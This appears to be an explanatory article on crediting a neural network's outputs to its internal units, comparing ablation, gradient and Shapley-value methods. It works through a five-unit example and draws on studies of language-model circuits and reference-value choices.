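# Attributing a neural network's output to its internal units: ablation, gradients and Shapley values

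## What has to be fixed before an output can be credited to a unit?

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, into another, such as a score for each thing the picture might show. It does this in steps called layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products (often with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so relu(x) = max(x, 0). The result for a given input is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and attribution is done afterwards, with the weights fixed.

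Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. It takes in the 784 pixels of an image, has two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 20 and 10 ReLU neurons, and ends in ten outputs, one per digit. It classified 94.64% of 10,000 test images correctly. Attribution to internal units tries to measure how much each of the 30 hidden neurons contributed to the classification by giving each unit a single score. A unit is any internal part that is scored as a whole, which is a neuron here and something larger in other studies.

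Researchers use much the same vocabulary when they attribute outputs to things other than units. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of attribution by what is scored. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, such as pixels or words. Data attribution scores training examples, most simply by deleting one and retraining the network. Component attribution, the subject here, scores parts of the trained network itself. The techniques overlap heavily, but their results can differ. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where the input scores show no reliance on a sensitive feature, while the component scores identify neurons that encode a biased pattern.

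Much of the theory was developed for attributing outputs to inputs, and one way to apply it to internal units is to treat a hidden layer as the input. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) explicitly treats the activations of one layer as simplified input features. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, object that the resulting scores leave out interactions with neurons in other layers. This omission is a real problem for ranking units across a whole network, but it matters much less when all the units in question are in one layer.

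### Four choices

The first choice is which parts of the network to treat as units. Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 convolutional filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Each filter is a small pattern detector that slides across the picture and produces a map of activations, but it gets a single score. In language models, candidate units include attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are ordinary layers of neurons applied at each position. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports separate results for heads together with whole MLP blocks, for single MLP neurons, and for neurons together with heads. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) works with single neurons.

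The same neuron in an unchanged network can appear unimportant when the units are neurons but vital when they are connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders and then damaged it piece by piece. Silencing the neuron they number 0, along with all eleven of its connections, had little effect on the game score. Cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other single connection.

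The target, the single number to explain, must be fixed next. For image classifiers, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw score of one class (a logit) in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, rather than the probability the network computes from it. They gave their reason for a related task, generating an image that scores highly for a class, but it also applies to attribution. The probabilities of all classes add up to one, so the probability of "dog" can rise just because the score of "cat" fell.

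The target can also be accuracy, but a unit's score then depends on which accuracy is measured. When Meyes and colleagues removed unit 3 from the first hidden layer of the digit network, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 percentage points, while accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7. Unit 3 would get a positive score under the first target and a negative score under the second, and both would be correct. The target also limits the choice of method. Accuracy counts right answers, so it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Ghorbani and Zou point out that their own procedure needs only a number measured on the damaged network, such as accuracy, loss or a gap in performance between groups of people, whereas gradient methods need a differentiable target.

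The reference value, the activation that stands for the unit being absent, must also be fixed. A missing neuron has no natural definition in a network, because the next layer's formula requires a number in that place. Meyes and colleagues used zero, while Ghorbani and Zou used the filter's mean output over a set of images. The choice is contentious enough to need its own discussion, but every score is a comparison with some reference. If the scores add up to a total, that total is the target's value minus its value at the reference, so changing the reference changes both the total and the units' shares of it.

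Last, the score may concern one input or an average over many. Simonyan and colleagues explained one picture at a time. Ghorbani and Zou mostly explained accuracy over batches of pictures, and they consider it a drawback that gradient-based unit scores mostly concern a single prediction. This is better described as a difference of purpose. Explaining why a network misread one scan requires a score for that scan, while deciding which units to remove to shrink the network calls for an average over many. An average can hide differences between inputs, though. Removing unit 19 from the digit network lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, but the damage fell mostly on the digit 1.

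In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a study should report its choices along with its scores. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement arises because scores with different references or different notions of absence measure different things. The advice to report these choices applies equally to attribution to units.

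### Where the three families come from

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with the reference value, reruns the rest of the network and records how much the target changes. The idea comes from the study of brain damage. In *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) recall the patients on whom early neurology relied. Phineas Gage's injury helped link social inhibition to the prefrontal cortex, and Victor Leborgne's case helped link speech production to the inferior frontal lobe. Henry Molaison, known as "patient H.M.", had severe trouble forming new memories after surgery removed most of his hippocampus. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring new memories (*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*).

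A lesion supports a causal claim, whereas brain imaging can show that a region is active during a task but not that the task depends on it. Brain lesions are still hard to interpret because they vary in size, the patient may have had earlier damage, and the brain may compensate. Most of these problems disappear in an artificial network, where the experimenter picks the unit, controls the damage exactly, keeps the weights fixed, and can undo the change with one line of code. Meyes and colleagues gave a simpler reason for borrowing the method from neuroscience. It had proved valuable on large, complex nervous systems such as the brain, so it seemed reasonable to try it on artificial networks.

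Gradient methods start from the slope of the target at a unit, which is how fast the target changes as the unit's activation changes slightly. They became popular largely through computer vision. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from a linear model, where a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear formula approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that formula are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. A single backward pass computes all of these derivatives, and their magnitudes, plotted as an image, form a saliency map. The same pass computes slopes at hidden units on its way to the pixels, so extending the method from inputs to units takes almost no extra computation.

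The Shapley value averages a unit's contribution over all the orders in which one could restore the units. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 to evaluate a player's prospects in a game of several people (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) illustrates it with players who each own a left or a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. With one left glove and two right ones, the players have one dollar to divide. The owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and each owner of a right glove about 17, because only the right glove is easy to replace.

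Researchers combined lesion experiments with game theory before either was applied to large networks. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* treats the parts of a living system as players and defines the worth of a group of players as the system's performance when only those parts are intact. The same definition works for a neural network if units replace parts and the target replaces performance.

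### A network with five units

The methods are easier to judge on a network whose workings are in plain view. Take five units in one layer, with activations a = 3, b = 1, c = 1, d = 1 and e = 1 on a particular input, and let the rest of the network compute

F = min(a + b, 1) + 3·relu(c + d − 1) + min(2e, 1).

The target is F, the reference value is zero for every unit, and there is one input. F is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 with every unit intact and 0 with every unit set to zero, so there are 5 points of output to explain.

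Two ReLUs can compute each minimum in F. For any s ≥ 0, min(s, 1) = relu(s) − relu(s − 1), because the second term is zero when s is at most 1, leaving s, and the difference is s − (s − 1) = 1 when s is larger. The sums here are never negative, because the activations are themselves outputs of ReLUs. So F is an ordinary small ReLU network. Its next layer has five neurons, relu(a + b), relu(a + b − 1), relu(c + d − 1), relu(2e) and relu(2e − 1), and the output adds them with weights 1, −1, 3, 1 and −1.

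| Block | Term in F | Value when intact | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | min(a + b, 1) | 1 | Redundant: either unit alone brings the term to 1 |
| c and d | 3·relu(c + d − 1) | 3 | Joint: the term is zero unless both units are intact |
| e | min(2e, 1) | 1 | Saturated: the term reaches its ceiling at e = 0.5, and e is already at 1 |

The block containing c and d is Shapley's glove market with one left glove, one right glove and a price of three dollars a pair. The blocks do not interact, which is not guaranteed in a trained network, so an odd score for one unit has its cause inside that unit's own block.

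A small network also makes it practical to evaluate every coalition. A coalition is a set of units left intact while all the others are held at their reference values, and the value function is the rule that gives the target for each coalition. Each unit is either in or out, so n units have 2ⁿ coalitions. Five units have 32, and twenty units, the size of the first hidden layer in the digit network, have 1,048,576. Running all of those on all 10,000 test images takes about 10.5 billion evaluations, but one ordinary computer can manage it because only 300 weights lie beyond that layer.

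The number of coalitions of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters has more than 5,000 digits, so Ghorbani and Zou had to sample them. Fakhar and Hilgetag also had to sample, and drew 1,000 random orderings for a far smaller network. A strange score from a sample could come from the method or from sampling error, whereas a score computed from every coalition has no sampling error.

The complete list does not determine how to divide the credit. It shows that the first term is 1 with a alone, with b alone, and with both together. Two people can agree on every entry and still disagree about whether a unit deserves any credit when another unit can fully replace it.

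## What does removing a unit show, and what should replace it?

The simplest score is a unit's removal effect, which is the target in the intact network minus the target after ablating that unit alone. Computing it for five units takes 6 runs, one with the intact network and one with each unit missing, instead of the 32 needed to cover every coalition.

After ablating a unit, we recompute only the later layers. Earlier layers keep their activations, so any difference in the target comes from the one altered activation.

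*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats a network as a causal model, a set of variables that are each computed from other variables by a function called a mechanism. A hard intervention replaces a chosen variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. A soft intervention replaces it with a different function, so the new value can still depend on the input. Setting a neuron to zero is a hard intervention, so the effect of removing it supports a causal claim, as the effect of a brain lesion does.

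In the five-unit network, with zero as the reference value, ablating a leaves the first term at min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, so a has a removal effect of 0, as does b. Ablating c reduces the second term from 3 to 3·relu(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, an effect of 3, and ablating d does the same. Ablating e removes the third term's whole value of 1. The effects add up to 0 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, although F is only 5, because c and d are each credited with the full 3 points they produce together, while a and b get no credit for their 1 point because they are redundant.

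Removing many units at once usually hurts a network whatever the units do, so a drop in the target should be compared with a baseline. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and ablated circuits, which are small sets of units that researchers hold responsible for one task. As a baseline for each circuit, they ablated a random set of the same size from outside it, with the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. They measured necessity as the accuracy after the random ablation minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the intact accuracy. Necessity averaged 0.56 for circuits picked by one gradient-based method and only 0.11 for those picked by another, so the second method's circuits mattered little more than random units.

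### Total and direct effects

Removing a unit measures its total effect on the output, including the effect of any resulting changes in later units. To measure only the direct effect, the experimenter holds all later units at their activations from the intact run, so the overwritten unit can affect the output only through its direct connection to the output.

A unit's total and direct effects can disagree completely. For example, a unit u with activation 1 might feed a later unit v = relu(1 − u) in a network whose output is u + v. In the intact network, v is 0 and the output is 1. If u is set to 0 and v recomputes, v rises to 1 and the output stays at 1, so the total effect of u is 0. If v is frozen at 0 instead, the output falls to 0, so the direct effect is 1. Unit u produces the output in the intact network, but v makes up for its loss when u is removed. In the five-unit network, c and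 d have nonzero total effects but no direct effects, because all five units reach F only through the five neurons of the next layer, and freezing those neurons makes every direct effect 0.

Direct effects are more useful in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because every component has a direct path to the output. As García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) describe in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, each attention head and MLP block reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. A linear map then turns the final vector into logits. A head's direct contribution to a logit is therefore roughly its output multiplied by the weights of that map, which can be computed without running the model again.

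Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, checked how well this shortcut predicts the total effect. They gave Pythia-410M, a small language model with 384 attention heads, prompts containing a string of 200 letters, each B or C, followed by a request for one of two unrelated words, "various" or "successful". Neither word is correct. The target is the difference between the two words' logits, and the behaviour to explain is the shift in this difference when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150, which they call the count effect.

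They sampled 500 sets of heads for each of four ways of ordering the letters. The summed direct contributions of a set correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with how much of the count effect disappeared when they zeroed the set. The sums are good enough for a shortlist, and they use them to halve the number of candidate heads before any ablation. The sums cannot replace the ablations, because the network normalises the residual stream before the last map, later layers respond nonlinearly, and a high correlation across sampled sets does not guarantee that two particular heads are ranked correctly.

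### Removing a unit and restoring it

An experimenter can also start from a damaged network and put one unit back. If all five units are at zero, restoring either a or b brings the first term to min(3, 1) = 1. Restoring either c or d has no effect while the other is missing.

| Unit | Lost by removing it from the intact network | Gained by restoring it when all are at zero |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 |
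| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 0 |
| d | 3 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 7 | 3 |

Only unit e gets the same score from removal and restoration. Researchers often describe removal as a test of whether a unit is necessary and restoration as a test of whether it is sufficient. Unit c is necessary but not sufficient for the second term, and unit a is sufficient but not necessary for the first. A study that reports only removal can therefore miss units like a, and one that reports only restoration can miss units like c.

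In language models the damaged starting point is usually a corrupted input. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The experimenter adds random noise to the model's representation of "Eiffel Tower", which makes the answer "Paris" much less likely. The experimenter then copies one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. The component's score is the share of the lost probability that this restores.

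Li and colleagues tested the same heads by removal and by restoration. For removal, they set the heads' outputs to zero at the last position of the prompt and measured what fraction of the count effect vanished. For restoration, they inserted the heads' average outputs on prompts with 150 Bs into a prompt with 50 Bs, and did the reverse. They measured how closely this reproduced the count effect, with 1 for an exact match and a penalty for overshooting. A single head scored 0.91 on removal and 0.97 on restoration when all the Bs came first, but twelve heads scored only 0.66 and 0.76 when all the Bs came last. Random heads from the same layers never averaged above 0.07 on removal.

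They required both tests because either can mislead on its own. Zeroing a head can remove the count effect by disrupting the model, so losing the effect doesn't show that the head carries the count. Inserting an activation from another run can change the answer even when the other heads would have preserved the effect after an ablation. The two tests also favour different heads. With the Bs last, the twelve heads chosen by direct contribution alone scored 0.70 on removal and 0.65 on restoration, which was better than the jointly chosen set on removal but clearly worse on restoration. Even a perfect restoration score would not show that the heads can produce the effect by themselves, since the rest of the model was still running.

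### Zero, mean, resampled and counterfactual values

All of these numbers depend on the reference value. Zero is the obvious choice for a ReLU neuron because a neuron that does not fire has an activation of zero. In a transformer, components only add to the residual stream, so adding a vector of zeros is the same as deleting the component, as García-Carrasco and colleagues point out. They used ablation to prune GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Starting from the last layer, they provisionally ablated each head and deleted it permanently if the model's predictions on one chosen task barely changed. The procedure can also cover the MLP blocks, and they used it to remove up to 83% of a model's parameters.

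Zero is not necessarily a neutral output. Many components never output anything close to zero, and zeroing one of them removes both the part of its output that varies with the input and a constant offset that later layers may depend on.

Mean ablation keeps a unit's constant offset, and in a transformer it amounts to replacing the component with a fixed bias term. A unit with the same activation on every input therefore has a removal effect of exactly 0 under mean ablation, even if the network depends on that constant, while its effect under zero ablation may be large. Both results are correct, because zero ablation measures whether the network needs the unit at all, while mean ablation measures whether it needs the unit's activation to vary.

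The mean also depends on which inputs are averaged. Li and Subramani averaged over altered prompts from the same task, separately for each position in the text. Their average preserves what all the task's prompts share, such as the question format, so it removes less information than an average over arbitrary text would.

Resampling replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random, so the replacement is always a value the unit actually takes. A single draw can resemble the original, so the experimenter averages the effect over many draws.

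A matched counterfactual activation comes from a deliberately chosen input. The standard example is indirect object identification, in which a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". The counterfactual prompt has the same wording but different names. Another common task is to complete "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Its counterfactual prompt changes the first year to one ending in 01, so that almost any completion is valid. Ablation then removes only what differs between the two prompts. A unit that responds to the sentence's grammar has nearly the same activation on both and gets a score near zero, as it should if the question is how the model picks the name.

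Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, list the drawbacks of using paired prompts. Someone has to write the pairs by hand for each task, the two prompts should match word for word except at a few positions, and suitable pairs may not exist for broad behaviours. The replacement also still depends on the original input, so it can carry useful information about that input. They call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the input (such as zero, the mean or a random resample) and partial otherwise.

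The choice of replacement changes the scores even in the five-unit network. Suppose each unit is on, with the activation given earlier, for half of all inputs and zero for the rest. The mean activation is then 1.5 for a and 0.5 for each other unit. On the input where all five units are on, the removal effects are as follows.

| Unit | Zero | Mean | Resampled, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
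| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| d | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 7 | 3 | 3.5 |

Resampling replaces e with 1 half the time, which changes nothing, and with 0 the other half, which lowers the output by 1, so the average effect is 0.5. Replacing e with its mean of 0.5 has no effect, because min(2e, 1) is still 1 there. For c, the mean gives 3·relu(0.5 + 1 − 1) = 1.5, the same as resampling, because the second term is linear in c between 0 and 1 while d is on. The effect of a counterfactual replacement for e would depend on the paired input: 1 if e is off in that input and 0 if it is on.

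The score of 0 for e is hard to defend, because this unit alone determines one point of the output. Mean ablation misses this because it replaces "on" or "off" with a value that has the same effect on the rest of the network as fully on.

### States the network never reaches

Training shapes the later layers only for the activations that ordinary inputs produce. An ablation can give those layers off-distribution activations, on which training has never corrected their behaviour. Setting e to 0.5 is one example, since e is otherwise always 0 or 1.

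Resampling avoids impossible values but can still create impossible combinations. Suppose c and d always switch on and off together. The second term, 3·relu(c + d − 1), is then 0 when both are off and 3 when both are on. Training could have produced 3d or 1.5·(c + d) instead, since all three formulas agree on every ordinary input. But when both are on, setting c to zero lowers the output by 3 under the actual formula, by 0 under 3d and by 1.5 under 1.5·(c + d). The effect of 3 is correct for this network, but it depends on how the network behaves with c off and d on, a state no input produces. Resampling c from an input where it is off creates the same state.

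When an experimenter replaces several units at once, the replacements can also be inconsistent with one another. Li and colleagues distinguish two ways to resample a set of heads. One takes all the new values from a single other prompt, which keeps them consistent with each other. The other uses a separate prompt for each head, which breaks up any pattern among them. Neither makes the new values consistent with the rest of the model.

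Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm that replacing a unit's value can do. Deletion removes the information the unit carried about this input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes later layers treat the input as a different one or gives them contradictory signals unlike anything in training. The measured effect of removing a unit includes both, but only deletion reflects how important the unit's information is.

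### The constant that does the least damage

Their remedy, optimal ablation, sets the unit to whatever constant hurts the network least. In symbols, the constant is

r* = the value of r that minimises the average over inputs x of L(M(x with the unit set to r), M(x)),

where M(x) is the intact network's output and L is a loss that grows as the damaged output moves away from it. For language models they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The unit's importance is the average loss that remains at r*. This makes it a score over a set of inputs, and it is never negative.

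Resampling e lowers F by 0.5 points on average when e is on and raises it by 0.5 when e is off, so the signed effects cancel to 0 over all inputs. Using a loss here avoids this cancellation because it counts both changes as damage.

The optimal constant, r*, is meant to show how well the network could have done without this unit. If two replacements both carry no information about the input and one of them hurts more, the extra harm cannot come from missing information. So the least harmful replacement is the right one to measure. No total ablation can do better than r*, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants. Each constant causes at least as much loss as r*, so their average does too.

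With squared error as the loss, setting unit e to r turns the third term into a constant t = min(2r, 1), while its true value is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the other half. The average squared error, (1 − t)²/2 + t²/2, is smallest at t = 0.5, which gives r* = 0.25 and an error of 0.25. Replacing e with zero, its mean or a resampled value gives an error of 0.5, so by Li and Janson's reasoning, half of the damage that those three methods measure is spoofing. For c, if d switches on and off independently of it, the best constant is the mean, with an error of 1.125, compared with 2.25 for zero or resampling.

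In real models the gap is larger. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small one at a time on the indirect object task. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 17.7% of the loss with resampling and 33.0% of the loss with the mean. The proof guarantees that these figures cannot exceed 100%, so only their size is new information. The comparison with counterfactuals is more informative because the proof does not guarantee agreement with them. The rank correlation between each method's ranking of components by importance and the counterfactual ranking was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

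A second piece of evidence comes from circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand. Li and Janson kept such a circuit intact, ablated everything else and measured the loss, then used an algorithm to search for circuits with a lower loss. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size for the indirect object task had a loss 29% lower than the handmade one. With the other replacements, the algorithm found smaller circuits with a loss 84 to 85% lower than the handmade one. If the handmade circuit contains the important parts, as its careful derivation suggests, most of its high loss under the older methods came from false signals in the ablated parts of the network.

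The choice of replacement also affects restoration experiments. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, they repeated causal tracing with an optimal constant in place of the noise. The best group of five neighbouring attention layers restored 42.6% of the lost probability, against a peak of 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 restored 1.7% on average, against 7.0% with noise. The higher peak is partly due to the fitting procedure, because they chose the constant to maximise the effect of restoring that particular group. The fitting cannot explain the drop in the middle layers, so the drop is better evidence that the optimal constant locates the relevant layers more precisely.

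Optimal ablation has its own drawbacks. No formula gives r*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The best constant for a unit also depends on which other units are removed, and they found it impractical to refit the constant for every candidate in search methods that try many circuits. The least harmful constant also may not be neutral. It may be an activation that the unit never has, and it may limit the damage by steering later layers towards the most common answer for the task. Li and Janson concede that some spoofing remains when every possible value conveys information to the network.

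### Do conclusions survive a change of replacement?

Li and Subramani ran their main experiments by replacing ablated units with zero, then repeated them with the mean. Their central finding is that circuits of single neurons are much more specific to their tasks than circuits of heads and MLP blocks. They measured specificity as the extra accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit rather than the circuits of the other five tasks. For circuits of heads and blocks, the extra loss was 0.7 percentage points with zero and 1.6 with the mean. For circuits of neurons, it was 29.4 points with zero and 36.1 with the mean. These figures are for circuits chosen by the first of two selection methods, and the second gave the same contrast. Across all pairs of tasks and circuits, the accuracy drops under the two replacements correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

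The agreement was weaker for the neuron circuits that the second method found in the two Llama models. Switching to the mean lowered their necessity from 0.48 to 0.39 in one model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other. These circuits were still clearly more important than random neurons, but changes of this size could reverse the ranking of two circuits with similar necessity.

Li and colleagues tested more replacements on fewer heads. They kept the selected heads fixed and tried eight combinations of a removal method with a restoration method, including means, matched prompts, both kinds of resampling and random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The lowest removal scores were 0.81 with the Bs first, 0.80 with alternating letters, 0.71 with random order and 0.52 with the Bs last. The lowest restoration scores for the same orderings were 0.84, 0.81, 0.68 and 0.57.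 All of these are far above what random heads achieved in the main experiment. But no ordering met both of the team's thresholds for a successful set of heads, 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for restoration, under every combination.

Both teams therefore found that a group of important units remains important under other replacements, although its exact score changes. Neither result shows that the ranking of single units is reliable. Zero and mean ablation can agree almost perfectly about whole circuits, where the damage ranges from negligible to total, but Li and Janson found a correlation of only 0.59 between the zero-ablation and counterfactual rankings of individual heads and blocks in GPT-2 Small. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the models and measures differ, but they suggest that a claim such as "this head matters more than that one" needs more checking than "these units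 matter more than random ones" and should come with results for at least two replacements.

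## When does removing one unit at a time mislead?

In the five-unit network, a and b each have a removal effect of 0, but removing both reduces the first term to min(0 + 0, 1) = 0, and F falls to 4. Removing one unit at a time therefore understates the joint effect of a and b. It overstates the joint effect of c and d. Their removal effects add up to 6 points, but removing c already makes the second term zero, so removing d as well doesn't lower F any further.

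The size of this error is the pairwise interaction. Let F be the target with every unit intact, F₋ᵢ the target after ablating unit i, and F₋ᵢⱼ the target after ablating units i and j together. Then

I(i, j) = F − F₋ᵢ − F₋ⱼ + F₋ᵢⱼ,

which is the sum of the two removal effects minus the effect of removing both units.

| Pair | Removal effects | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
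| a and b | 0 and 0 | 1 | 5 − 5 − 5 + 4 = −1 |
| c and d | 3 and 3 | 3 | 5 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 3 |
| a and c | 0 and 3 | 3 | 5 − 5 − 2 + 2 = 0 |

All other pairs also have an interaction of 0, because units from different blocks feed separate terms of F. The interactions explain both wrong totals in the previous section. The removal effects added up to 7, which is the true total of 5 plus the sum of the interactions (−1 + 3 = 2). The gains from restoring each unit to a fully ablated network added up to 3, which is 5 minus that sum.

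A negative interaction indicates redundancy only if the units raise the target. Suppose units p and q both have activation 1, and either one is enough to suppress the target, as in 1 − min(p + q, 1). The target is 0 with either unit or both, and 1 with neither, so the interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. The interaction is positive even though p and q are as redundant as a and b.

### One unit split in two

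The effect of removing a unit can change even when the network's function does not. We can replace e with two units, e₁ and e₂, each with half of e's incoming weights and half its bias, and let both feed the sum that e used to feed. Since relu(x/2) = relu(x)/2, each new unit has half of e's activation on every input. The third term becomes min(2(e₁ + e₂), 1), and the network's output stays the same on every input.

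On the input used so far, e₁ and e₂ are both 0.5. Removing e₁ leaves min(2 · 0.5, 1) = 1, so its removal effect is 0, and the same holds for e₂. In the old network, unit e had a removal effect of 1. Someone who shrinks the new network by deleting every unit with no removal effect would delete both copies and lower the output by 1.

Splitting does this to e because e is saturated. If c is split instead, each half has an activation of 0.5, and removing one half lowers the second term from 3 to 3·relu(0.5 + 1 − 1) = 1.5. The two effects of 1.5 add up to c's original 3. Splitting a unit is therefore harmless when the target changes linearly as the unit goes from its activation to its reference value, but not when a ceiling or threshold lies in between. Mean ablation also left 0.5 in the sum, so it gave e a score of 0 for the same reason.

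### Overdetermined causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the theory of causation behind ablation. On the counterfactual theory, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause is present and would not have happened without it. Ablation tests the second condition. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the shattering depends on neither, even though the rocks caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that an effect has several causes and each is sufficient by itself.

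Mueller draws the network version as a causal graph in which two neurons, A₁ and A₂, have arrows to a later neuron B, which produces the behaviour. Either A₁ or A₂ alone raises B almost to its maximum, so ablating just one of them barely changes B. A researcher who ablates neurons one at a time and draws an arrow for each visible effect gets a graph that contains B but neither A₁ nor A₂. Units a and b correspond to A₁ and A₂, with B = min(a + b, 1).

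The two neurons need not have the same function. In Mueller's example, A₁ detects geographical terms, A₂ detects political terms, and B predicts the names of countries. If every test question contains both kinds of term, either neuron can compensate when the other is removed. Questions with only one kind of term would reveal each neuron's effect, so Mueller recommends varied inputs.

The second graph shows preemption. Suzy's rock now arrives first, so Billy's has nothing left to hit. In the network, A₁ drives B and also blocks A₂, which would drive B if A₁ were absent. Mueller writes that ablation finds A₁ immediately but finds A₂ only after A₁ is gone. This is true if the backup is weaker than the original. If the backup compensates completely, removing either unit alone doesn't change the output. In the earlier network with output u + v and v = relu(1 − u), v makes up for the loss of u,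 and removing v has no effect because it is already 0.

That network outputs 1 if u, v or both are left in place and 0 if both are removed, just like the block containing a and b. Ablations that record only the output therefore cannot distinguish a permanent duplicate from a backup that switches on when needed. Checking the activations in the intact network reveals the difference, because a and b are both active while v is 0.

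Counterfactual dependence is also not transitive. A hiker sees a boulder rolling towards her, ducks and survives. Her survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but she would have survived without the boulder. To build a network with the same structure, let unit s have activation 1, let unit g copy s, and let the output be 1 − relu(s − g). Ablating g lowers the output from 1 to 0. Ablating s also turns g off, so the output stays at 1. Unit s therefore has no removal effect, even though it controls g, which has a removal effect of 1.

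Mueller shows that this can hide units in Pythia-70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. Earlier researchers had found a learned feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but their circuit included nothing that fed into it. Mueller reran their method with that feature's activation as the target, instead of the difference between two logits. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in any order in the next, and for increasing sequences after that. Changing the target recovered units that had too little effect on the final output to pass the original test. The drawback is a larger circuit, because many units affect some later unit without mattering much to the behaviour.

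Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same output, each usually adds something measurable, so ablation can find them all. The evidence for redundancy was indirect, namely that developers can prune trained networks, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without losing much performance. Mueller still argues that missing even a few units matters, because some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant than others, and a method that misses redundant units would then consistently miss those behaviours.

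### What joint removal repairs

Removing a and b together reveals the effect that single removals miss. Removing pairs fails, however, when three units are interchangeable, as in min(x + y + z, 1) with every activation at 1. Any one of them is enough to keep the output at 1, so removing a pair does not change the output, every pairwise interaction is 0, and only removing all three has an effect. Finding every redundant group with certainty requires trying every combination. The 20 units in the first hidden layer of the digit network form a manageable 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, but the filters of Inception-v3 form about 148 million pairs.

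Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, in which the researcher removes the most important unit, then the most important of those that remain, and so on. In the five-unit network, greedy search would first remove c or d, which loses 3 points, and then e, which loses 1 point. Removing any one of the remaining units would then have no effect, and a search that stops there would miss the 1 point that a and b share.

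A remedy that takes less computation, which Mueller also recommends, is to test each unit by both removal and restoration and keep it if either has an effect. This rule keeps all five units in the example. It also keeps x, y and z, since any of them alone restores the output. But it fails when the output needs two of three units, as in min(relu(x + y + z − 1), 1). Removing one unit leaves two, which is enough, and restoring one to a fully ablated network is not enough. All three units therefore score 0 on both tests, although removing any two of them reduces the output to 0.

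Removing a and b together shows that they are jointly worth 1 point, but dividing that point between them requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value. Each additional ablation also takes the network further off-distribution, so an effect that appears only after removing ten units may reflect how the network behaves in a state it would never reach without ablation.

### Two small networks

Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from the first hidden layer of their digit network to look for redundancy. Removing unit 12 alone lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, the largest drop for any single unit. When they removed unit 19 as well, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it had classified correctly after either removal alone. Of all the pairs they observed, units 4 and 16 had the joint effect that most exceeded the sum of the two separate effects.

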